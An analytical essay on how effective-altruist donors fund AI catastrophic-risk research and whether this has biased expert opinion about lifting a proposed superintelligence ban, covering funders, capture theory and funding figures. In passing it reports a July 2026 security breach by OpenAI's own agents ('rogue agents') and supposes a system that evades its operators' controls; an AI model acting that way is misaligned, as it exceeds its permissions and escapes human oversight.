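# Philanthropic funding of AI risk work and the claim that it has biased expert opinion

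## The funders, the proposed ban and the charge against them

A small group of wealthy donors, most with ties to the effective altruism movement, funds much of the independent research and policy work on catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or harm on a comparable scale. Critics charge that this money has produced a class of experts inclined to see high risk. A proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, would be lifted only with "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence was safe. The critics argue that these experts would withhold their agreement indefinitely, making the ban permanent.

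### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find, through evidence and reasoning, where money and work do the most good. An AFP explainer that The Standard ran in October 2026 traces it to a 1972 argument by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. He argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up larger comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 two finance professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, quit their jobs to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do per dollar. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to give at least a tenth of their income to fight global poverty. The movement's other big causes today are factory farming and global catastrophes.

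Concern about AI reached effective altruism by two routes. One was longtermism, which Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* describes as the belief that protecting future generations is a key moral priority of the present. For a longtermist, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also rules out all the people who would have come after them. The other route, according to the explainer in The Standard, was rationalism, an internet community whose central figure, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, began warning in the 2000s that a superintelligence might kill everyone. Many people belong to both movements. Yudkowsky's warnings began years before the best known of the present funders took up AI safety in 2015, so that funder's money cannot have been the source of the worry, though it may have helped the worry spread.

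That funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It compares causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropy already goes to it) and tractability (how far extra money would help) (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky rated AI risk extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability. He announced a bigger "bet" on it that year than on the organisation's other focus areas, though not necessarily a bigger budget.

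None of this required a belief that catastrophe was likely. Alexander Berger, the organisation's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the original thinking was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Suppose a set of grants lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives in expectation, before counting future generations. The result is the same whether the chance started at 2 per cent or at 50, because it depends only on the size of the reduction. A donor could therefore hold a modest risk estimate (the probability a person gives to such a catastrophe) and still give a great deal of money to the cause. Those making the charge must also show that the people who received the money came to hold high estimates, or already held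 them and got the money partly for that reason.

### The funders

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). For most of its history its employees worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for that one foundation, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), though other donors now give through it too. The organisation says it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety, but it also funds more than a dozen other causes. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that roughly half of its 2026 giving is expected to go to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends.

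Jaan Tallinn became known as a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing service Kazaa. His profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also lists him as a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and of a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. He makes some of his donations through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started in 2019 with about $2 million that originally came from him. The fund collects applications, and a changing group of assessors recommends which ones donors should support. Tallinn's published priorities guide the assessors, who can depart from them and sometimes do.

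The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. It campaigns and gives grants, and grants made up more than half of its spending in 2025. Elon Musk funded its first grant programme. According to the institute's *Finances* page, its largest donor "by far" since 2021 has been Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, who gave without conditions and has no part in its decisions. Tallinn, a past donor, does take part in them as one of five directors. The institute refuses money from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence.

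Natalie Cargill founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018. It mainly advises donors rather than giving away a fortune of its own. According to its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, it offers people who give over $1 million a year tailored grant recommendations and pooled funds such as the Frontier AI Fund. It also runs a smaller fund that anyone can pay into, and reported on an EA discussion forum that 2,171 donors contributed to it in 2025.

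Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a vocal supporter of EA, financed the FTX Future Fund, which lasted nine months. At its launch in February 2022, the fund planned to give away at least $100 million within a year. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reported that it had awarded $160 million by September, some of it for work outside AI, such as a universal COVID-19 vaccine. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund's leaders resigned together, saying that they expected it to be unable to honour many of its grants. In 2024 a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. The episode damaged EA's reputation and left grantees seeking money in a field with few other funders.

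These donors and advisers have long dealt with one another. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early cause report by Coefficient Giving, lists conversations that GiveWell held with Tallinn in 2011, when what became Open Philanthropy was still choosing its causes. Tallinn was a major donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Open Philanthropy gave Longview early operating money. The FTX Future Fund gave Longview $15 million while MacAskill, an adviser to the fund, and Nick Beckstead, its chief executive, were both advisers to Longview. Many grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round name both Tallinn and Moskovitz.

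Several of the funders also have close ties to the AI industry. Tallinn invested in the AI company DeepMind and sat on its board. Bankman-Fried was an early investor in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei and once shared a home with her brother Dario, who runs the company. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", which suggests that some outsiders see the two as linked. These ties lend the charge some support by showing how small the circle is, but they also count against the idea that the donors simply want AI stopped.

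### The Statement on Superintelligence

The proposed ban comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. In a single sentence, the letter calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should not be lifted before there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (the consensus condition) and "strong public buy-in". Public support alone therefore could not end the ban while scientists disagreed.

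The signatories are a strange mix. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. Hardin's launch announcement for the Future of Life Institute, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026, the later date now shown on the institute's website), also listed the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and five Nobel laureates. Within weeks, the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported eight laureates, as well as researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. By July 2026 there were 71,390 signatures, so most people had signed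 within weeks of the launch. The Center for AI Safety, which had published its own letter on extinction risk in 2023, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety in its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

Nobody would mistake Steve Bannon for the product of an effective altruist fellowship, and the breadth of the list is a fair answer to anyone who claims that only the donors' own people want a ban. It is a weaker answer to the charge about lifting one. Dukes, actors and strategists have no say in a scientific consensus, and their support bears on the second condition. So does the poll of Americans that the institute released on the same day, in which 64 per cent held that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. (Max Tegmark,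 the institute's president, announced that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", which looks like the 5 per cent subtracted from a hundred and counts everyone without an opinion as an opponent.)

The text does not specify who counts as a scientist, how large a majority is "broad", or who would announce the consensus. The scope of the ban also varies slightly. The Statement's preamble refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the launch announcement refers to "most" of them, which is a lower bar. Russell, who signed, said in the same announcement that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. On his reading, developers could end the prohibition by doing the safety work. The critics reply that this helps only if the people who assess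 that work are willing to approve it.

### The charge as an argument

Critics rarely set out the whole charge in one place. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. A few like-minded donors supply most of the money for independent work on AI risk.
2. Their grants and fellowships select people who see high risk, or shape people until they do.
3. Expert opinion is therefore more pessimistic than the evidence warrants.
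4. These experts would decide whether the world had met the consensus condition.

Conclusion: the ban would stay even if people could build superintelligence safely.

The first premise covers only independent work, so it leaves out researchers employed by AI companies and academics who live on public grants or university salaries. Berger partly concedes the premise for the part of the field he funds. Asked whether AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research would exist without philanthropy, he said that this infrastructure "clearly would not". Redwood is a grantee that OpenAI brought in to help analyse a security breach by its own agents in July 2026. Berger meant his answer as a defence of the funding, on the grounds that governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves, but a critic can also cite it in support of the first premise.

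The second premise could be true even if nobody lied or took orders. Donors who believe the danger is real will naturally pay people who want to work on it, and few people want to spend a career on a danger they think is imaginary.

The main difficulty with premise 3 is the word "therefore", which joins two claims that can each be true without the other. The first, pessimist capture, is that funding has made an expert group more pessimistic about AI than it would be if donors had given money without regard to views. The second is that the group is more pessimistic than the evidence warrants. A medical charity in 1955 that hired only doctors convinced that smoking causes lung cancer would have had a very unrepresentative staff, but the staff would have been right. A profession can also be wrong when nobody has paid its members to believe anything. Evidence about grants and careers affects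 how much weight an expert's opinion deserves as testimony, but it cannot settle how dangerous superintelligence is. A critic who wants to establish all of premise 3 needs separate evidence that the risk estimates are too high.

The fourth premise fills a gap in the Statement by assuming that the donors' grantees, or people who think as they do, would be numerous or senior enough among the judges to block a consensus. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that these experts would still refuse to agree after good evidence of safety had appeared.

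Three groups make all or part of this charge. Researchers who study the harms AI systems already do, such as discriminatory decisions about jobs or benefits, object that the donors' money has drawn attention to a speculative catastrophe and away from people suffering now. Industry figures who think the fears are overstated have targeted Coefficient Giving, as Smith reports, and many in the Trump administration believe that EA feeds unfounded and exaggerated alarm about AI, an attack that intensified in 2026. Dissenters inside the field, some of whom take catastrophic risk seriously themselves, complain that people who share the funders' outlook get money and standing more easily. The groups agree on little beyond the first two premises. For example, a researcher of present-day harms may not want superintelligence built at all, and would then have little objection to a ban that never lifts.

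## What it means for experts to be captured

Economists and lawyers developed the idea of capture to describe government regulators long before anyone applied it to AI researchers. The word has since gained several meanings, and how hard it is to prove the charge against AI risk funders depends on which one a critic means.

### From regulators to experts

Discussions of capture usually start with the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation they live under and shape it for their own benefit, above all to hold back competitors. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic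 Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler also wrote that some "other group of like-minded people" might use the state as an industry does, so his theory could apply to a philanthropic movement.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, proposed a stricter definition of capture because they thought people diagnosed it far too easily. On their definition, an industry captures a regulator when it repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, through its own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture must give an account of the public interest that could be shown to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused a significant part of that shift. They add that activists who value safety more than the public does could also capture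 a regulator. Their example of weak evidence is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because it would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, though it records only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected to happen. A grantmaker's stated hope of shaping a field is equally weak evidence of capture.

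Much of what critics say about AI risk grants better fits a looser idea, cultural capture. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) tried to explain why American bank regulators gave the banks so much of what they wanted before the crash, without assuming that anyone took bribes. He described three influences that work independently of the quality of an argument. People more readily adopt the positions of those they see as part of their own group (identity), those they look up to (status) and those they know socially (relationships). A regulator may have gone to the same law school as a bank's lawyer, earn a fraction of her salary and have children at the same school as hers. Experiments support the general tendency. In one, experimenters labelled some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz, in effect at random, and other players then offered the stars more money. All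 three influences are probably common among AI risk funders and the people around them, because the circle is so small.

Cultural capture is very hard to prove, as the inventor of the concept admits. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the hard part was telling it apart from "plain old ideology". When readers asked how he could show that it happens, Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded the point "completely". One of his comparisons illustrates the difficulty. Some critics call the US Environmental Protection Agency a captive of environmental groups, but people who apply to work there probably care about the environment already. Their sympathy with the groups needs no further explanation, and the same reasoning applies to people who apply for jobs in AI safety.

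Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, approached the problem by studying money in the US Congress. In *Republic, Lost*, Lessig (2011) uses the term "dependence corruption" for cases where people in an institution come to depend on an influence that distracts them from the institution's purpose. He imagines a medical professor who teaches students to choose among competing drugs and earns regular speaking fees from one of the manufacturers. Nobody asks her to recommend anything, but she buys a house on a lake and knows that the company can see what she recommends, and her judgement may drift. Lessig notes that the research gives reason to think such money biases doctors but does not prove it.

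A critic can charge that experts are captured without proving a motive. Following the political theorist Dennis Thompson, Lessig (2013), in *Institutional Corruptions*, says that convicting an individual requires showing a knowing exchange, while convicting an institution requires showing only that its conditions tend to produce favours for benefits and that this tendency damages its purpose. A researcher who lives on one-year grants from a donor with well-known opinions depends on that donor, whatever she privately thinks. But this standard is loose, and critics can be tempted to use the word "capture" without being clear about the problem. Charles (2014), in *Corruption Temptation*, makes a similar criticism of reformers, including Lessig, who use the word "corruption" and then struggle to find a remedy because they are unsure what the problem is.

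All these theories began with officials, who make decisions, whereas experts mostly give advice. In *Preventing Economists' Capture*, Zingales (2014) applied the idea to experts by asking why economists, who think regulators are so prone to capture, should be immune to it themselves. Economists also want information that companies control, an appreciative audience and well-paid side work. He reports that journals are more likely to publish papers whose conclusions favour company managers, and that such papers are cited more often. He also thinks economists who write for a wide public may cater to critics of business, because demand for such criticism is so strong. Charities do not pay large salaries, so they cannot sway regulators with the prospect of a lucrative job. By that reasoning, wherever AI companies offer researchers more money than charities do, career incentives favour the companies'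 view of the risk, and the claim that philanthropy has biased experts needs some other mechanism.

### Bribes, lobbying and honest agreement

In a bribe, two people knowingly trade a payment for a verdict. Lobbying is usually more open, with the lobbyist asking an official for a decision on a client's behalf. An AI safety group that sends staff to meet senators is lobbying, whether or not anyone has captured its experts. Persuasion works through the content of an argument, and Kwak regards it as uncontroversial that interest groups should try it. A rough test is whether the argument would have moved the listener if it had come from a stranger with no money, prestige or mutual friends. An expert and a donor can also honestly agree without persuasion, having reached the same view separately. The grant then changes how the expert spends their time but not their opinion.

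Experts can be captured as a group even when each of them honestly agrees with the donor. Suppose twenty sincere researchers apply for funding, ten of them worried about AI and ten not, and the donor funds the ten who are worried. The donor has corrupted nobody, but anyone who later surveys the grantees will find that all of them are worried and may take this for the considered judgement of the field.

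### The counterfactual test

Pessimist capture is therefore a property of a group. A group is captured if its risk estimates are higher than they would have been had donors given the same amount of money for the same subject without regard to applicants' views. Under such blind grants, assessors would judge methods and track records without learning how likely an applicant thinks catastrophe is. If blind grants would have produced a group whose average risk estimate was 10 per cent, and the actual grants produced one whose average was 20 per cent, the extent of capture is ten percentage points. The captured group would still be too optimistic if the evidence warranted an estimate of 30 per cent.

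This test sets a lower standard than Carpenter and Moss do. It doesn't require bad intent, so donors who sincerely backed the best people they knew could still have captured the experts, and it doesn't require an account of the public interest. Meeting the lower standard also proves less. Carpenter and Moss recognise "weak capture", in which a special interest has reduced the good that regulation does but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Similarly, the public could be better off with a captured body of experts than with none.

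It is easy to make the wrong comparison. In a world with no grants at all, many of these researchers might have joined AI companies or dropped the subject, and their opinions could have changed for those reasons instead. Nor will AI researchers at large serve as the yardstick. A blind fund for research on asteroid strikes would still hear mostly from people who worry about asteroids. Since that self-selection would happen anyway, a raw gap between AI safety researchers and other computer scientists will tend to overstate what the donors did. (Critics who think the donors should have paid for work on present-day harms instead have a complaint about attention, which this test does not address.)

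Funding and pessimism may go together for four reasons, each of which would leave a different trace.

- Selection of entrants: donors choose worried applicants, or worried people apply more often because they expect a welcome. Their estimates would be high before the first grant.
- Influence on recipients: people grow more worried once they have the money, whether through Kwak's three channels or through concern about renewal. Their estimates would rise after the grant, and by more than those of similar people without one.
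- Loss of dissenters: doubters leave, lose their funding or stop speaking up. Those who left would have lower estimates than those who stayed.
- Reverse causation: the alarm came first and drew the money, because the same evidence persuaded donors and experts alike. People who studied that evidence without a grant would be about as worried.

Reverse causation is the only one of the four mechanisms that never counts as capture under the test, because experts' estimates would have been the same if donors had awarded grants without considering their views. The other three count as capture to the extent that they result from donors taking views into account. All four can operate at once, even in one person's career.

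A researcher funded by a donor might warn that a certain kind of system will evade its operators' controls, and turn out to be right. Her case would show that a critic cannot infer from a grant alone that a researcher is wrong. It would not show that funded researchers as a group are unbiased, because the donor may have picked her over nine calmer colleagues for her pessimism, and a pessimistic forecaster is right whenever things go badly.

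An expert who was alarmed before receiving any grant, as Yudkowsky was, is a different case. If donors later funded people because they agreed with him, the average risk estimate among funded experts rose even though his own view did not change. Pointing to such early believers therefore answers the charge that funding changed experts' views, but not the charge that donors selected experts who already held them.

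A sceptic paid by an AI company cannot be an example of pessimist capture, but the same test can be applied in reverse, by asking whether the company's researchers would be more worried if it had hired without regard to candidates' views. Perhaps they would not, since the sceptic may have been calm for years before joining. The question still matters, because a critic who treats company researchers as the neutral standard may be comparing one biased group with another.

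### The genetic fallacy

Even if a critic proves that experts have been captured, the experts may still be right. Philosophers call judging a belief merely by its origin the genetic fallacy. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, gives an extreme example. Researchers in Nazi Germany discovered that smoking harms bystanders, and Hitler, who hated smoking, gave his own money to an institute that studied the dangers of tobacco. When Western countries considered smoking bans much later, the tobacco industry was quick to bring up this history, even though the researchers were right about the harm.

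The origin of a belief can still matter to whether we should accept it. According to *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay from the rationalist community, people trusted the chess computer Deep Blue because they understood how its program searched for moves, even though they could not evaluate the position themselves. Klement, in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, identifies a respectable form of argument that infers a belief is probably true from the best explanation of why people hold it. Appeals to expert opinion often have this form: most experts think AI is dangerous, the best explanation is that the evidence points that way, so AI probably is dangerous. Klement adds that facts about origins can also refute such arguments. If donors picked the experts for their views, the experts' agreement has a second explanation and is weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, but that does not make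 it evidence that AI is safe.

The funding source matters to people who have to take an expert's word. Someone who can check a proof or rerun an experiment can ignore who paid for it, but few legislators could check whether a superintelligence would stay under control. Lessig gives the example of BPA, a chemical used in plastics. Of 176 studies of low doses, none of the 13 sponsored by industry found harm, while 152 of the other 163 did. Lessig expects these figures to make most readers less sure that BPA is safe. They do not prove that money altered any result, and an industry representative attributed the gap to differences in what the studies set out to measure. A donor who earns nothing from a finding of danger has less at stake than a manufacturer, but grantees may still know which finding the donor expects.

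### How much to discount a pessimist

The size of the discount depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a government asks two experts whether a particular system is safe. One is unfiltered, meaning nobody selected or paid them for their views, and the other is disposed to pessimism. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

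| | Unfiltered expert | Disposed pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of saying "unsafe" if the system is unsafe | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Probability of saying "unsafe" if the system is safe | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Likelihood ratio of "unsafe", in favour of danger | 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 | 0.98 ÷ 0.7 = 1.4 |
| Likelihood ratio of "safe", in favour of safety | 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 | 0.3 ÷ 0.02 = 15 |

A listener who starts out thinking the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe multiplies those even odds by the ratio. The unfiltered expert's warning raises the probability of danger from 50 to about 82 per cent. The disposed pessimist's warning raises it only to about 58 per cent, because the pessimist also warns about most safe systems. The pessimist's assurance, however, is stronger evidence than the unfiltered expert's. It cuts the probability of danger to about 6 per cent rather than about 11, because the pessimist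 almost never calls an unsafe system safe.

Even the discounted warning has a ratio above 1, so it is slight evidence of danger and should not make a critic more confident of safety. Five independent warnings of this kind would have a combined ratio of about 5.4, more than one warning from the unfiltered expert, though grantees who read the same papers and talk to the same people are unlikely to be independent. The pessimist's approval is strong assurance, but the pessimist approves only three safe systems in ten, compared with eight for the unfiltered expert. This difference matters a great deal to any rule that counts votes.

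All this assumes that the pessimist still responds to evidence. Someone who says "unsafe" 98 per cent of the time, whether or not the system is safe, has a ratio of 1 for both verdicts, so a listener can ignore them. It therefore matters a great deal whether funded experts have a high standard of proof or closed minds, and high risk estimates alone cannot show which.

A listener seldom knows which kind of expert is speaking. Lessig compares this position to that of a parent who learns that the school bus driver has been charged with drunk driving. The parent may think the charge is probably false and still rationally drive the child to school. In the example above, a listener who thinks there is a 50% chance that the expert is a disposed pessimist should assign the warning a ratio of about 2.1, less than half its value from an expert known to be unfiltered. Critics who have reasonable grounds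 for suspecting capture can therefore justify discounting a warning substantially before they have proved it.

The same reasoning applies to people on an AI company's payroll. Swapping the figures to describe an expert disposed to optimism gives "safe" a ratio of 1.4 and "unsafe" a ratio of 15. An employee who calls their company's system dangerous therefore deserves more attention than a safety campaigner who says the same thing.

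## How concentrated the money is, and what the funders want

Donors can bias a whole field of experts only if they fund a large part of it and want roughly the same thing. The first premise of the charge is mostly right about how concentrated the money is, since one organisation directs more than half of the philanthropic funding for AI safety. Its description of the donors as like-minded is harder to defend. They agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but the largest donor does not ask for a ban, and those who want tight restrictions appear to give much less.

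### Adding up the giving

Nobody keeps official statistics on AI safety giving. The broadest figures come from an informal tally that a contributor to an EA discussion site compiled in 2026, mostly from public pages and partly by guesswork. The table gives these figures in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Public grant records for 2025 |
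| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | A staff member's figure for 2025; first half of 2026, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate from grants announced so far |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | A job advertisement for 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Middle of a planned range of 20 to 40 for 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | One grant programme for 2025; estimate for 2026 |
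| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | New in 2026 |
| Smaller funds | about 20 | about 20 | Mostly estimates |
| Total | about 555 | about 1,790 | Simple sum |

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss non-profit, and Schmidt Sciences is the research foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy.

On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided 72 per cent of the money in 2025 and is forecast to provide 56 per cent in 2026. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' shares. One divided by that sum gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. For AI safety giving, that number is about 1.9 funders in 2025 and 2.7 in 2026. If the forecasts hold, the field is becoming less dependent on one funder, though its funding was close to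 a monopoly in 2025.

The largest entry roughly matches the funder's own account. Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, writes in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Her figure for 2025 is lower than the tally's $400 million, probably because the two count different things. She counts "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", which may or may not include grants for AI policy. The tally's compiler added up public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, and the name of one suggests that it covers catastrophic risks in general. Using her figure lowers Coefficient's share for 2025 only slightly, from 72 to 69 per cent.

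Coefficient's commitments can also cover several years of spending. Its recent grants include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Counted in full when Coefficient makes them, those two grants come to about $138 million, but they will pay out only about $58 million a year. This may explain why Coefficient's totals are hard to reconcile. Berger told Smith in September that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, about half of it for global health. Adding more than $1 billion for AI and more than $150 million for biosecurity would bring the total above $2 billion, before counting farm animals and everything else.

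Longview's entry is less reliable. Longview mainly advises other people, so its total counts money that it directed, and a donor or another fund may report the same gift. The 2026 forecast is based on a running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The compiler doubled that rise to estimate the full year, but one or two very large gifts in the spring could make the result far too high. The OpenAI Foundation's entry is weak because, although TNW reports that the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, most of that is for other causes, and even its "AI resilience" programme includes work on how AI affects young people.

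Some money is counted twice. For example, Lightcone Commons gives away money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, and Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes small grants. These overlaps are too small to matter much, since removing both organisations from the 2026 column would raise Coefficient's share by less than one percentage point.

The table's omissions matter more. It has no row for the Future of Life Institute, which makes grants, and it excludes safety teams inside AI companies, government institutes and public research grants to universities. Companies do not publish what their safety teams cost, but the sums could be large. Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people he tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at the big AI companies. If those companies employed 500 safety researchers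 at a hypothetical but not unreasonable average cost of $1 million each, the payroll would nearly equal all the philanthropy in the 2025 column.

Governments have spent less. Britain announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the task force that became its AI Security Institute, and the US Congress allotted up to $10 million to the American institute in 2024. Both figures are old, but Coefficient's commitments in August 2026 were more than double the two combined. Berger told Smith that government institutes have also struggled to keep their staff. Much of the money available for studying catastrophic AI risk outside AI companies and governments therefore passes through Coefficient.

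### When the largest donor says no

Coefficient also directs money from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. According to Berger's letter, those donors supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed across all causes in 2025, or about a fifth. The amount they gave more than doubled within a year, but the couple still supplied most of the money, so work the couple dislikes can be hard to fund.

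Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI, for example. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on Coefficient's AI governance grants, confirmed this on an EA forum in *lukeprog’s quick takes*, when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy. A critic replied that the foundation's position would deter people from starting groups to do this work, because the other donors Open Philanthropy advised turned down most of its suggestions. Muehlhauser answered that millions of dollars were available and that years of searching had produced only a few good proposals.

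Both of them could be right. People who expect a refusal may never apply, so a grantmaker who is sincerely looking for them will see few proposals. The same could happen with researchers who think the danger is small. Muehlhauser says Open Philanthropy has funded hundreds of people who disagree with it in major ways, some of them about whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all, but a list of grantees cannot show who decided not to apply.

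The grantmakers also have similar backgrounds. A writer on an EA forum reviewed the AI safety staff of Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the smaller Long-Term Future Fund, and found only a few with experience of grantmaking outside effective altruism. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes a similar lack of variety among the groups funded to lobby. He wants more political spending on AI safety, but complains that a handful of organisations in Washington follow one strategy, leaving new donors few alternatives. He admits to some bias, because he liked a bill that those organisations opposed.

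### What the other side spends

Tuna said in Forbes India's *Change agents* that hundreds of billions of dollars are going into making AI more capable. All the philanthropy in the table is tiny by comparison, but money spent on data centres does not pay anyone to judge whether superintelligence would be safe, so it is a poor measure of influence over expert opinion. Similarly, an oil company's research grants, lobbying and job offers would be a better guide to its influence over climate scientists than its spending on drilling rigs. Spending on data centres does show how much the companies could lose from a ban, and so how strong a motive they have to oppose one.

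Election spending is a fairer comparison, because it buys influence over some of the same decisions. Leading the Future, which wants a single national approach to AI regulation, is a network of super PACs, groups that may spend without limit on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). It had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* (2026). Meta set aside another $65 million for two groups that work on state elections.

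The main opposing group, Public First Action, supports candidates who favour more government oversight. It had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic had pledged the first $20 million in February, on the condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* concludes that at least $5.5 million that Public First Action passed on to super PACs must therefore have come from donors it does not name. The super PACs' named donors include Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

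Leading the Future and Meta together account for about $205 million, more than two and a half times what Public First Action raised. But the safety side's largest known donor, Anthropic, is also an AI company. If its money counts as industry money, then technology companies, their executives and investors supplied roughly $245 million of the $285 million that both sides raised for elections.

Large sums did not reliably produce results. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million in spending by the two networks during the primaries. Of this, $21.3 million went on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and who lost. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed also lost in November.

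A complete comparison would look beyond elections and set the industry's lobbying against the philanthropies' grants to think tanks and fellowships in Washington, but Oehlsen's totals do not list those grants separately. The available figures suggest that philanthropists dominate independent research on AI risk but are far from dominating the wider debate about what governments should do.

### Investments in the companies

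Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Both companies presented themselves at the time as unusually serious about safety, so the donors may have thought that careful developers were better than careless ones. Someone who fears AI could reasonably take that position, but a donor who wanted to stop AI development would be unlikely to help pay for it.

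Forbes India reports that neither the couple nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI. Their stake in Anthropic was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, more than Coefficient committed to AI safety that year. They had moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025 to direct any large return to philanthropy and, in Tuna's words, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The transfer removes most of their personal motive for wanting Anthropic to prosper, but they still have a philanthropic one, since a ban that cut the value of Anthropic's shares would leave less to give away.

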